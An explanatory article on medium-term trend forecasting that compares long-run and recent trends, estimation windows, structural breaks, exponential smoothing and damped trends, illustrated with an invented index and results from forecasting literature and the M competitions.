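# Medium-term forecasting when conditions change fast: weighing long-run trends against recent ones

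## Why two trends can give two different forecasts

Trend forecasting means measuring how fast something has been changing and projecting all or part of that rate into the future. Demographers project populations this way, economists project output, and energy analysts project the spread of solar panels. The forecaster has to choose how far back to measure. When conditions have changed fast, a long period and a short one can give forecasts different enough to call for different decisions.

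A hypothetical index stood at 100 twenty years ago. It rose by 2 points a year for fifteen years, to 130, and then by 14 points a year for five years, to 200 today. Its average gain over the twenty years was 5 points a year. A forecaster who projects that average expects the index to reach 225 in five years, while one who projects the rate of the last five years expects 270. Projecting percentage growth instead would make both forecasts higher, because each year's growth builds on the last.

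| Rate projected from today's 200 | In 1 year | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty-year rate, 5 points a year | 205 | 225 | 250 |
| Five-year rate, 14 points a year | 214 | 270 | 340 |
| Twenty-year rate, 3.5% a year | 207 | 238 | 283 |
| Five-year rate, 9.0% a year | 218 | 308 | 473 |

The same record therefore gives forecasts ranging from 225 to 308 for the same date, all calculated correctly. The gap grows as the forecast extends further ahead. After one year, the two point-a-year projections differ by 9, which ordinary noise could easily hide. After ten years, they differ by 90, and the two percentage projections differ by about 190.

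Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, under *Time series patterns*, defines a trend as a long-term increase or decrease in the data, not necessarily linear, but does not specify how long "long-term" is. Analysts looking at the same chart tend to agree on whether it has a trend, yet de Villiers (2011), in *Consideration of Trends in Time Series (Digest Summary)*, reported that the major econometrics texts share no accepted definition of one. It is therefore safer to state which data each trend covers. Here, the long-run trend is the rate of change over the whole available record (5 points a year for the index), and the recent trend is the rate over only the latest part (14 points a year).

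The forecast horizon is the time from the day someone makes a forecast to the day it comes due. A baseline forecast is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "same rate as before", that a more elaborate method has to beat. The same textbook, under *Some simple forecasting methods*, notes that one of these rules can be the best method available. For the index, "no change" gives 200 at every horizon, but "same rate as before" could give 225 or 270 five years out, depending on how far back the forecaster looks.

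A structural break, as *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (2018) uses the term, is a lasting change in the process that produces the data. Suppose the index had one five years ago. Its long-run trend of 5 points a year then matches none of the actual years, because it averages fifteen slow years with five fast ones. Similarly, in an example from *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026), a window of 500 observations with a break in the middle gives a mean halfway between the old level and the new one. A break this large is hard to miss on a chart, but small ones are harder to spot. The standard least-squares method for dating a break also works less well the smaller the shift, and according to the 2018 paper, it will often place a small break at the very edge of the data.

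### The medium term

The medium term runs from roughly two to ten years ahead, far enough to leave time to prepare and near enough that forecasts can be dated and checked. Vipul Naik's 2014 series of posts on forecasting helps explain why this range is awkward. One post, *Using the logarithmic timeline to understand the future*, looked for a common standard for comparing forecasts over different intervals. Another sorted forecasts by how far ahead they look and which methods work at that range.

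Naik started with the present, which calls for measurement more than prediction. To forecast tomorrow, a forecaster can assume that things stay as they are, ask people what they intend to do, and correct for known differences. For example, a forecaster can predict which restaurants will be open in Chicago tomorrow by listing the ones open today and checking whether there is a festival. These methods become less reliable a few steps further out, because small daily changes accumulate and people revise their plans in response to one another. Formal models are most useful at this range because they can trace the consequences of a change, as when an economic model carries one quarter's shock into the next two quarters.

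Then the models lose coherence too, because errors in the starting assumptions, too small to measure, grow into large differences, and errors in the model itself add to them. This is where Naik's medium term begins. General knowledge of the field stays useful, such as which feedbacks return a quantity to its usual level, which ones amplify a change, and how large a market could plausibly get. Naik also allowed trend extrapolation, but only where something justifies it, and he wondered whether such cases are rare. Dates still matter at this range, since the question is what will happen within a particular interval or when a milestone will arrive. In his long term, dates are too uncertain to be useful, and a writer can only describe what that future world might look like.

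Naik gave no span in years, but his examples fit the range of two to ten years reasonably well. They were founding a company, building a city's transport system and seeing the first effects of a health-care law. He judged, very crudely by his own account, that better forecasts would help most over this range. Some users would agree. When the Independent Evaluation Office of the International Monetary Fund surveyed people who use the Fund's forecasts, more than half of the private-sector respondents, but only about a third of country authorities, rated the medium-term forecasts as more important for policy discussions than the short-term ones. Anyone who can change course easily can probably get by on short forecasts, renewed often, so Naik's claim seems strongest for commitments that are hard to undo, such as a metro line.

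### The weather comparison

Naik's clearest example comes from weather forecasting, which has two simple rules. Persistence means forecasting that tomorrow will be like today, and climatology means forecasting the average for that time of year. According to Naik's *Lessons from weather forecasting and its history*, no method consistently beat both until the end of the 19th century, and climatology was the better of the two at a week or more ahead. Naik wrote in 2014 that simulations of the atmosphere did somewhat better than either rule for about five days ahead and only a little better than climatology from five to ten days, and that climatology was generally the better forecast after that.

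Five-day weather forecasts are now as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, according to the American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, in its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, reported that its AI system's errors were 5 to 15% smaller than those of its physics-based system for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Even with these improvements, forecasters still have to fall back on the climate average at longer ranges. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) found that an AI weather model's advantage over climatology ran out at seven to ten days for temperature and wind. The advantage may last longer for air pressure, particularly in the tropics.

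The advantage also fades at two speeds. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that skill falls quickly up to about 10 to 15 days and much more slowly afterwards, because the remaining skill comes from parts of the climate system that change over weeks or months. The most useful lesson of the comparison for other fields is probably that forecasters working beyond the range of detailed models should look for whatever changes slowly.

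Forecasters can't always fall back on the long-run average, because it can itself be out of date. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence from weather forecasting in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* and agreed that weather models often do worse than climatology after about ten days. They wrote that a well-calibrated forecast should then revert to climate statistics, but that global warming may be shifting those statistics.

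Economic forecasters have a similar problem in the medium term, where they switch from one method to another. The Australian economist Saul Eslake observed in *Forecasting is more than just luck* (2014) that many near-term forecasts extrapolate recent developments, while long-term ones tend to assume growth at a "trend rate". Businesses often need to know whether recent trends will continue or whether the risk of a break has risen, and neither method answers that question.

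### Two versions of the choice

"Long trend or recent trend" can describe two different problems. In one, the forecaster has a single series and must decide how much of it to measure. Climate normals are an example. A normal is an average of past weather, usually over 30 years, that serves both as a forecast of typical conditions and as a fixed benchmark for measuring change. One period can serve both purposes if the climate is stable. The World Meteorological Organization's guidelines on normals explain that this fails when the climate is warming, since averages for 1981–2010 were much more likely to represent conditions in 2017 than averages for 1961–1990 were. Updating the normals every year would give the best predictions but would be impractical for many countries, so the WMO updates them every ten years and keeps 1961–1990 as the benchmark.

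Forecasters lose little by discarding old data when they predict most averages and totals. The WMO found that 10 to 12 years of data predict these about as well as the standard 30. But rare events need longer records. In most climates, 30 years is too short to reliably identify the driest 5% of years, so Australia's drought statistics use rainfall records going back to 1900. How much past data to use depends on what is being forecast as well as on how fast conditions are changing.

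The other version of the choice is between a well-established pattern and an emerging trend, a structural change that is only beginning to show. The emerging trend is still a small part of the total, so measuring the total over a shorter window barely helps. In another invented case, an industry has sales of 100, of which 98 come from an old product growing at 1% a year and 2 from a new product growing at 40%. Total sales grew by 1.3% a year over the past five years and by 1.6% in the latest year. Projecting those rates ten years ahead gives 114 and 117, while projecting each product separately gives 166, with the new product making up over a third of sales.

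The figure of 166 depends on the new product's fast growth continuing. If that growth drops to 10% a year after five years, the total is only 126. The dispute in this version is mostly about how long the fast growth can last, and the total provides very little evidence about that. A forecaster needs evidence about the new product's costs, buyers and supply limits.

An emerging trend may also have no identifiable starting date. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026), which develops a statistical method for detecting breaks, notes that structural changes can be gradual, or weak yet persistent, so that the evidence spreads over several neighbouring dates. It may then make more sense to estimate the probability that a break occurred within a span of years.

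The two versions can occur together. *Chapter II. The Medium-Term* (1978), in the *National Institute Economic Review*, observed that medium-term projections often depend critically on extrapolating past trends. It also noted growing evidence that recession, inflation and floating exchange rates had fundamentally altered some of those trends after 1973. The *Review*'s forecasters had about five years of data from the new conditions, and had to decide how much of the older record still applied and which of the changes since 1973 would last.

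### Modest forecasts and two opposite errors

In this situation, a forecaster does well to make a modest forecast, meaning one that covers a limited horizon, starts from a simple baseline, gives a range, and is specific enough to score later. Such a forecast can still predict large changes. If a quantity has doubled every two years for a decade, the same rate means another doubling in the next two years, and a forecaster who expects much less needs a reason.

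The case for simple baselines rests largely on their track record. In *Ten thoughts on forecasting for policy*, the economist Jonathan Wright (2017) argued that "ridiculously simple forecasts" are hard to beat beyond the very short term. Examples are forecasts that exchange rates will stay where they are and that GDP growth will vary randomly around a constant average. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, describes simple methods as quite robust and less prone than complex ones to overfitting, which means mistaking noise in past data for a pattern. But a baseline's success depends on the conditions behind it. Wright noted that his own simple inflation forecast, which moves from an estimate of the current rate to a steady state, depends for its success on an effective central bank.

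Forecasters can give a range even at long horizons. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2021) built ranges that should contain the outcome 68% of the time, for horizons of up to 50 years, and checked them against historical data from many countries. For GDP growth, inflation and labour productivity growth, the ranges from several of their models contained the outcome close to 68% of the time in the median country. For the invented index, a modest forecast might be "between 205 and 285 in five years' time, with 80% probability". That range covers both the long-run and the recent trend, though the outcome could still fall outside it.

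Without a range, a forecaster tends to make one of two opposite errors. One is to assume that a brief spurt will continue. The essay *Generalizing from One Trend* gives the example of *Dow 36,000*, a 1999 book that took the stock market's recent gains as a sign of much larger ones to come, shortly before the dot-com bubble burst. A reader commenting on the essay thought that 36,000 was a reasonable prediction in 1999 and that the real fault was overconfidence.

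The other error is to keep using an average that no longer applies, or to keep expecting a return to it. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) collects examples. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, United Nations projections repeatedly showed the decline levelling off, but it continued. Year after year, official energy outlooks projected that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. No such trend lasts for ever, so the forecasters were right about the eventual shape of the curve. But they were wrong about when it would flatten, and a medium-term forecast depends mostly on that timing.

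A close fit to recent data can't show which error is more likely because, as *Technological forecasting* points out, exponential growth looks the same as the early part of an S-shaped curve that will later flatten. The two errors also differ in size. If the invented index falls back to its old pace of 2 points a year, it will stand at 210 in five years, and a forecast based on the recent trend will be 60 points too high. If it keeps rising by 14 points a year, a forecast based on the twenty-year rate will be 45 points too low.

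## How much of the past to use

An estimation window is the stretch of past data that a forecaster uses to measure a trend. For the invented index, a twenty-year window gives a trend of 5 points a year and a five-year window gives 14. The longer window averages out more of the year-to-year noise, but if conditions have changed, it includes years that no longer reflect the current rate. The shorter window leaves those years out, but its estimate is noisier. Which window is better depends on how large the change was compared with the noise, and in a simple case a forecaster can calculate the answer exactly.

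### The trade-off in a simple case

In a random walk with drift, a series moves each year by a steady amount, the drift, plus a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A forecaster wants to estimate the current drift from m years of changes, but the drift shifted by Δ just before the last k years.

The average of the last k changes is right on average and has a variance of σ²/k. The average of all m changes has a smaller variance, σ²/m, but m−k of those changes came from the old drift, so it misses the current drift by Δ(m−k)/m. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of this bias. The recent window therefore has the smaller error when

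σ²/k < σ²/m + Δ²(m−k)²/m²

which simplifies to

Δ² > σ²(1/k + 1/(m−k)).

The right-hand side is the square of the standard error of the difference between the two segments' averages. That standard error is the typical amount by which noise alone would separate the averages. So the forecaster should drop the old data once the change in drift is larger than its own standard error. This is a looser threshold than the usual test of statistical significance, which requires about two standard errors. *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2011) derives the same error formula for a window of any length.

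The forecast horizon doesn't appear in the condition, so the same window is more accurate at one year and at ten, although the choice matters more at ten. An error in the estimated drift causes a forecast error proportional to the horizon h, so its contribution to the squared error is multiplied by h² for both windows, and future noise adds hσ² to both. The result holds only if the new drift persists. If growth might slow before the forecast date, the forecaster also needs something like a damped trend, which flattens as the horizon lengthens.

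Suppose that each year's change in the index has a standard deviation of 10 points around its drift (σ = 10), that we have twenty years of data (m = 20), and that the drift may have changed five years ago (k = 5). The threshold is then √(100/5 + 100/15), or about 5.2 points a year.

A forecaster doesn't have to choose one window or the other, and can instead take a weighted average of the old segment's drift and the recent one. The weight on the old drift that minimises the mean squared error is

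(σ²/k) / (σ²/k + σ²/(m−k) + Δ²).

| True change in drift (Δ) | Typical error, all 20 years | Typical error, last 5 years | Best weight on old drift | Typical error with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.39 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 0.16 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 0.12 | 4.2 |

The errors in the table are root mean squared errors in the estimated drift, in points a year. With no change, the best weight on the old segment is 0.75, which is its share of the data. At Δ = 5, the two windows are almost equally accurate, and a mixture beats both by a fair margin. Above Δ = 10, the old data improves the estimate very little.

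### The size of the change is itself an estimate

The formula uses the true Δ, but the forecaster has only an estimate of it. In the index, the two segments averaged 2 and 14 points a year, an observed difference of 12 with a standard error of 5.2. Putting 12 into the formula gives a weight of 0.12 on the old drift, a current drift of 12.6 points a year and a forecast of 263 in five years. But two standard errors either side of 12 gives a range of 1.7 to 22.3. A Δ of 1.7 would give a weight of 0.68 and a forecast of 229, while a Δ of 22.3 would give a weight of 0.04 and a forecast of 268.

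Noise also makes observed changes look too big. Even if the drift had never changed, the two averages would typically differ by about 4 points a year. On average, the squared difference overstates the true Δ² by the squared standard error, which is about 27 here. Subtracting 27 from the observed 144 raises the weight on the old drift only slightly, to 0.14, because the observed change was large. The correction would matter much more if the observed change were smaller.

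Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, studied this problem in regressions, where a break changes how one variable depends on others. The standard practice was to estimate the model only on data from after the break. They showed that it can be better to keep some earlier data, and more of it when the break is small or recent, or when the series was less noisy before the break than after it. In simulations, a method that estimated the break and calculated how much old data to keep generally did slightly worse than dropping everything before the estimated break, because errors in the break's estimated date and size fed into the calculation. The best-weight formula is therefore probably more useful for deciding whether to favor older or recent data than for setting a precise weight.

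Their simulations also show how much forecast accuracy depends on knowing when the change happened. The figures below come from samples of 100 observations with a change after the 75th. Each is a mean squared forecast error divided by the error from using the whole sample, so values under 1 are improvements.

| What changed | Post-break data, date known | Post-break data, date estimated | Average over many windows |
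|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Effect of a predictor, from 1 to 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Effect of a predictor, from 1 to 2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Noise only, standard deviation from 1 to 4 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.04 |

Averaging over windows beat estimating the break date for the smaller break, but estimating the date was clearly better for the larger one, which is easier to date. In the last row, where only the noise had increased, a forecaster who knew the exact date of the change and discarded the earlier data did 17% worse than one who kept everything. This matters when the recent period is turbulent, because a series can become more volatile without its trend changing.

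### Averaging over windows

Averaging over windows means making the same forecast many times, starting the data at a different date each time, and taking the mean. It doesn't require estimating when the break happened or how large it was. Recent observations fall inside every window and old ones inside only the longest, so old data still count, but less.

Averaging the drift estimates from every window of five to twenty years gives 7.7 points a year for the index. This puts the index at 238 in five years, far below the 263 from the best-weight formula. When a break is large and the forecaster is sure of it, averaging gives the old data too much weight.

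In Pesaran and Pick's calculations, averaging raised the mean squared error by only about 1% of the noise variance when there were 100 observations and no break. When a break as large as one standard deviation of the noise came ten observations before the end, averaging lowered the error by about a third of that variance compared with using all the observations. Averaging also did better than estimating the break date by a standard method for breaks of up to three-quarters of a standard deviation, but worse at a full one. By that measure, the index's change of 1.2 standard deviations would be large enough to favour estimating the break date, though five annual observations are very few to estimate it from.

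Their test on real data was less decisive. They forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock indices, in a sample that ended in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Averaging within a three-year window gave a typical error about 3% smaller than using only the data after the last detected break, and the improvement was statistically significant for 40% of the indices. But a forecast from all past data did almost as well, and averaging did not significantly improve on it for any index. Weekly returns are so noisy that even a good estimate of their mean hardly reduces the error.

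*Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2010) reports a broader test on about 200 British and American economic series. The table gives each method's average forecast error relative to the error from using the full sample.

| Method | UK 1992–99 | UK 2000–08 | US 1975–86 | US 1986–97 | US 1998–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch for breaks, then phase in a new model | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
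| Last 40 quarters only | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over windows | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Discount old data slowly | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Discount old data fast | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.31 |

Averaging was the best method for the UK, with errors 8 to 10% smaller, but it made little difference for the US until the last period. This is probably because the UK series had more breaks. A standard test found them in 33 of the 94 UK series but only 6 of the 97 US series. The researchers recommended averaging as a default, which seems fair, since its worst average result in the table is a 3% loss.

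Some studies look for a single good window instead. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) tested windows of 60 to 360 months on monthly inflation, forecasting one and six months ahead. Accuracy improved strongly as the window grew from 60 to 120 months, and windows of 120 to 240 months gave the best balance. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) tested a procedure that picks the window automatically, for models that condense many series into a few common factors. In simulations with a break or gradual change, the procedure cut the typical error by at least 0.28 relative to the full sample's, and its accuracy stayed close to the full sample's when nothing had changed.

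Those results may not carry over to a short annual series, which has fewer observations in total than most of these windows. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concluded that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose a window. It also warned that if a short window falls in a calm period, the forecaster will underestimate how uncertain the future is. This happened in the financial crisis, when the short windows in use contained none of the earlier turbulence. To avoid this, a forecaster can take the trend from recent data and the width of the forecast range from the longest record available.

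### Forgetting gradually

A window gives every observation inside it equal weight and leaves out the rest. Exponential smoothing gives each observation a weight that shrinks by a constant factor with each period that passes. The latest has weight α, the one before it α(1−α), and the one before that α(1−α)². According to the textbook chapter *Exponential smoothing*, the technique goes back to work by Brown, Holt and Winters in the late 1950s and led to some of the most successful forecasting methods.

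The weight on a yearly change in the index halves about every six and a half years when α = 0.1, and about every three years when α = 0.2. The next table compares the resulting forecasts with the others, using weights scaled to add up to one over the twenty years.

| Method | Estimated drift, points a year | Index in five years |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty years | 5.0 | 225 |
| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.1 | 7.6 | 238 |
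| Average over windows of 5 to 20 years | 7.7 | 238 |
| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.2 | 10.2 | 251 |
| Best weight if Δ = 12 | 12.6 | 263 |
| Last five years | 14.0 | 270 |

*High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* cites work by Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich on how the best weights for past data depend on the kind of change. If the parameters shift often and by small amounts, the best weights are roughly those of exponential smoothing, which decline gradually with the age of the data. For rare, large shifts, the best weights form a step, with one value before the break and another after it, as in the two-segment formula above.

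The local linear trend model gives a basis for choosing α. It describes a series as a level plus a slope, which is the current growth rate, and allows for three kinds of shock. Measurement noise affects a single observation, a level shock permanently moves the level without changing the growth rate, and a slope shock permanently changes the growth rate. If slope shocks are large relative to the other two, old data soon become outdated and the forecaster should discount them quickly. If slope shocks are small, most apparent changes in growth are noise and a long memory is better.

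For a series measured without error, the best α over a long record is (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2, where q is the variance of the lasting shocks to the drift divided by the variance of the temporary noise in each year's change. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, α is about 0.10 when the yearly shocks to the drift have a standard deviation of 1 point, 0.18 when it is 2 points, and 0.39 when it is 5.

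Twenty observations are unlikely to be enough to estimate q precisely. A drift that wanders by 1 point a year would typically move about 4.5 points in twenty years, which is less than the standard error of the change in the worked example. The ratio may also change over time. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, let it vary in the simpler version of the model, which has a level but no slope, so that the speed of forgetting varies too. He applied this extended model to inflation.

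In Eklund and colleagues' results, discounting old data too fast did more harm than discounting it too slowly. Their fast version, which averaged forecasts with α of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, did worse than the full sample in every period for both countries. In their simulations, it reduced the typical error by 42% after the largest upward shift in the mean that they tested, but increased it by about 25% when nothing had changed. Averaging over windows reduced the error by 27% after the same shift and increased it by 1% when nothing had changed.

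They also found that the ranking of the methods depends on how breaks change the mean. In theory, exponential smoothing was the best method in a simple model where each shift adds to the last, so that the mean wanders, and the worst where each shift draws a new mean around the same long-run average. A forecaster should therefore ask whether growth in this field has tended to return to a normal rate after past spurts. If it has, data from before the latest spurt are more useful than their age suggests.

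### Recovering after a break

Forecasters usually can't predict a break, but they can choose a method that adapts soon after one. Many economic models include a long-run average or equilibrium and project a return to it. As Petropoulos and colleagues recount, Clements and Hendry showed in the late 1990s that such models make large, systematic errors when the equilibrium shifts. The models keep forecasting a return to the old equilibrium, so they err in the same direction period after period.

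Fitted trend lines have a similar problem. A straight line fitted by least squares to the index's twenty-year record rises by 4 points a year and reaches only 169 today, although the index stands at 200. In five years the line reaches 189, so a forecaster who extends it unintentionally predicts a fall. Adding today's 31-point gap to the forecast raises it to 220.

In its simplest form, an intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. Differencing replaces the model's old averages with the most recent values. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, compared these methods to insurance. They reduce repeated errors in the same direction after a break, but make forecasts noisier in normal times because they also carry over the latest random error.

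In one-period-ahead tests on British data, a standard model that predicted annual GDP growth from its own past values had a typical error of 1.65 percentage points from early 2008 to mid-2011. An intercept correction cut this to 0.98. But in forecasts of the unemployment rate for 2009 to 2014, the same correction raised the best model's typical error from 0.79 points to 1.13. Although output had fallen by about 6%, unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, and its relationship with interest rates and growth held, so there was no break to correct for. The fast-adapting methods were more accurate in two earlier periods when unemployment did shift, 1944–49 and 1975–80.

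An intercept correction mainly fixes the starting point. It raised the forecast for the index from 189 to 220 but left the growth rate at 4 points a year, so a medium-term forecaster still has to decide how much of the recent growth rate to project. Nearly all the tests in this literature cover forecasts one or, at most, a few periods ahead. For a five-year forecast, their evidence on where to start is therefore more directly useful than their evidence on what growth rate to project.

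### Why breaks are found late

Standard tests for a break need some data from after it. According to Eklund and colleagues, these tests typically assume that the last 5 to 15% of the sample contains no break, so with twenty years of annual data they can't detect one in the last one to three years. Even after that, the forecaster has to wait for enough new data to distinguish the break from noise.

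The index has noise of 10 points and fifteen years of earlier data. Suppose a forecaster accepts a change only when the gap between the two averages exceeds two standard errors. A rise in drift of 12 points a year has a better than even chance of passing this test after four years, and a rise of 10 points after six. A rise of 5 points never reaches even odds, because the fifteen-year average is too imprecise. Yet from the sixth year on, the recent window would give the smaller expected error for that 5-point rise, even though the test would probably miss it.

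These waiting times also assume that the forecaster knows when the change occurred and is only checking whether it was real. Having to estimate the date as well makes the task harder. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations with 100 observations, the estimated date of a large break at observation 75 averaged 62. That average seems to count runs with no detected break as very early dates, so it reflects missed breaks as well as misdated ones. With 200 observations and a large break at observation 100, the estimates averaged 98 to 99. Pesaran and Pick noted that a forecaster with plenty of data on both sides of a break can measure it well, but may no longer need to, because the recent data are enough on their own.

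Testing more often doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster who runs a new test every quarter will eventually find a break by chance. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests on overlapping data produce fewer, and statisticians have designed stricter thresholds for repeated testing, but these thresholds also make real breaks harder to detect. When Eklund and colleagues simulated this kind of monitoring, it never did worse than ignoring breaks and usually did only slightly better.

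### Choosing the start date after seeing the data

Forecasters often choose the start of a "recent trend" by finding where a chart bends. They then estimate the new slope from the same data, which makes it too steep on average. In a random walk with drift, for example, the average change over a window depends only on the first and last values. An upward bend is likely to fall on an unusually low year, and starting the window there raises the estimate.

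Suppose that the drift has never changed, that each year's noise is again 10 points, and that a forecaster computes the twenty-year and five-year rates and reports the higher one. That rate will be too high by 1.5 points a year on average. If the forecaster also considers a three-year rate, the bias rises to 2.6 points a year, or about 13 points in a five-year forecast. A forecaster who sincerely believes that growth has accelerated and looks for the start of the acceleration will make the same error, and one looking for a slowdown will underestimate growth.

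The best protection against a biased start date is to choose one from outside the series, such as the year a subsidy began or a factory opened, preferably before looking at the growth rates. If no such date exists, the forecaster can average over windows of different lengths, or wait for a few new observations and measure the slope on those alone. Anyone quoting a recent doubling time for AI ability, such as those estimated by the evaluator METR, also has to choose a start date.

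Showing the rate for several start dates takes almost no work and lets readers judge how much the choice matters. For the index, the rate is 14 points a year over the last five years, 12 over six, 8 over ten and 6 over fifteen. Moving the start from five years ago to six lowers the five-year forecast by 10 points.

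## How long a recent growth rate lasts

A forecaster can measure a recent growth rate correctly and still be wrong to project it. A factory may double its output in a year by adding a night shift, but it can't add the same shift again the next year. A good estimation window helps establish that the invented index has lately risen by about 14 points a year, but not whether it will keep doing so for ten more years. A single series rarely contains enough past spurts to show how long they last, so most of the evidence has to come from other series.

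### Damped trends

A damped trend flattens with the horizon, and its forecast for h periods ahead is

level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × slope

where the level is the current value of the series, the slope is its current change per period, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. Each period's projected increase is φ times the one before. If φ = 1, the trend continues in a straight line, and if φ = 0, the forecast is "no change". With φ = 0.8, the sum in brackets comes to 3.57 at ten periods, so the projected rise is about 3.6 times the slope instead of 10 times. It never exceeds φ/(1−φ), or 4 times the slope, however far ahead the forecast goes.

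| φ | Index in 1 year | In 5 years | In 10 years | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 211 | 238 | 250 | 256 |
| 0.9 | 213 | 252 | 282 | 326 |
| 0.95 | 213 | 260 | 307 | 466 |
| 1 (no damping) | 214 | 270 | 340 | no limit |

The choice of φ moves the forecast by only 3 points at one year but by 90 at ten.

Gardner and McKenzie developed and tested the damped trend method in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985). Everette Gardner was then working for the US Navy, where forecasts of demand for spare parts kept coming out too high. He later tried the method on a real inventory system that had been using forecasts with no trend, as he recalled in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (2015). The damped trend allowed the same service with 7% less invested in stock, while an undamped trend consistently overestimated demand.

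*Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2009) interprets φ as the probability that the current trend survives each period. If growth is zero on average once the trend ends, the expected growth i periods ahead is φ^i times the slope, and the damped forecast adds up these amounts. On average, the trend lasts another φ/(1−φ) periods, which is four years for φ = 0.8 and nine for φ = 0.9.

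On this interpretation, the damped line is an average of many possible futures and may not resemble any of them. With φ = 0.8, the index has a 20% chance of losing its trend in the first year and an 11% chance of keeping it for all ten years. The central forecast for year ten is 250, but a 90% range should extend to roughly 340.

In the standard formula, growth fades to zero. If a series has a normal growth rate, the forecaster can instead damp only the growth above that rate. If the index's old pace of 2 points a year is normal, the excess is 12 points a year, and the ten-year forecast with φ = 0.8 is 200 + 20 + 3.57 × 12, or about 263. The forecaster can also damp percentage growth instead of points. With φ = 0.8, the index's recent growth of 9% a year gives a ten-year forecast of 272, compared with 473 undamped.

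Software usually chooses φ by minimising the errors of forecasts one period ahead. In a short annual series, these errors are weak evidence about φ. Moving φ from 0.8 to 1 changes next year's forecast for the index by only 2.8 points, while the yearly noise is 10 points. Detecting a difference that small at two standard errors would take about 50 years of one-year-ahead errors, even if the slope were known. A forecaster with twenty observations therefore has to choose φ mostly from experience with similar series.

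### Damping in the forecasting competitions

The M competitions, named after their organiser Spyros Makridakis, are the largest source of such experience. Researchers forecast business, economic and demographic series, and the organisers compare the forecasts with later values they held back. The first competition, published in 1982, used 1,001 series. The third, in 2000, used 3,003, and the fourth used 100,000 (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018, *The M4 Competition*).

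In the first competition, methods that projected a straight line typically overshot at long horizons. When Gardner and McKenzie reran the test, the mean percentage error was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% without. The gap was small one period ahead (8.3% and 8.7%) and larger eighteen periods ahead (21.7% and 24.8%). Median errors were much closer, at 8.4% and 8.8%, so damping helped mostly by avoiding very bad forecasts. Changing how they set the undamped method's starting values had a larger effect than damping, cutting that method's error from 22.9% to 18.1%.

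These results are of little use for judging the medium term, because the eighteen-period forecasts were for monthly series and so covered only a year and a half. The yearly forecasts went six years ahead. In a subset of 111 series that the paper examined by type, most of the yearly series had a strong trend, the fitted method damped only about a fifth of them, and damping made almost no difference to accuracy.

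Damping was more common in the third competition. Gardner and McKenzie found that the fitted method damped the trend in 84% of all series, or in 70% with starting values set a different way. For annual series, the two figures were 71% and 57%. The share depends a lot on this technical setting, which is another reason not to rely heavily on a φ fitted to one series.

The fourth competition is the best test for medium-term forecasting because it included 23,000 yearly series, again with forecasts up to six years ahead. Löning and Király (2020) replicated its main results in *Forecasting with sktime*. The table shows average percentage errors, each measured relative to the average of the forecast and the outcome.

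| Method | Yearly, 6 years ahead | Quarterly, 2 years ahead | Monthly, 18 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, apart from seasonal pattern | 16.3 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Undamped trend | 17.0 | 10.7 | 15.4 |
| Damped trend | 15.4 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Theta | 14.4 | 10.3 | 13.0 |

In the replication, projecting the recent trend in full on yearly data did slightly worse than assuming no change. In the original results the two were equal, because the undamped trend's error was 0.7 points lower. On the competition's other measure, which scales each error by the typical past change in the series, the undamped trend beat "no change" by about 6% and the damped trend beat it by about 12%. The damped trend did best on both measures, but whether an undamped trend is better than none depends on the error measure.

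Theta, the most accurate method in the table for yearly data, fits a straight line to the whole series and projects half of its slope from a smoothed estimate of the current level. In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) built a simpler version that halves the average growth rate over the whole record. Its error on yearly data was 13.6%, about a sixth below that of "no change". They listed "dampen trends/growth rates" first among their forecasting principles.

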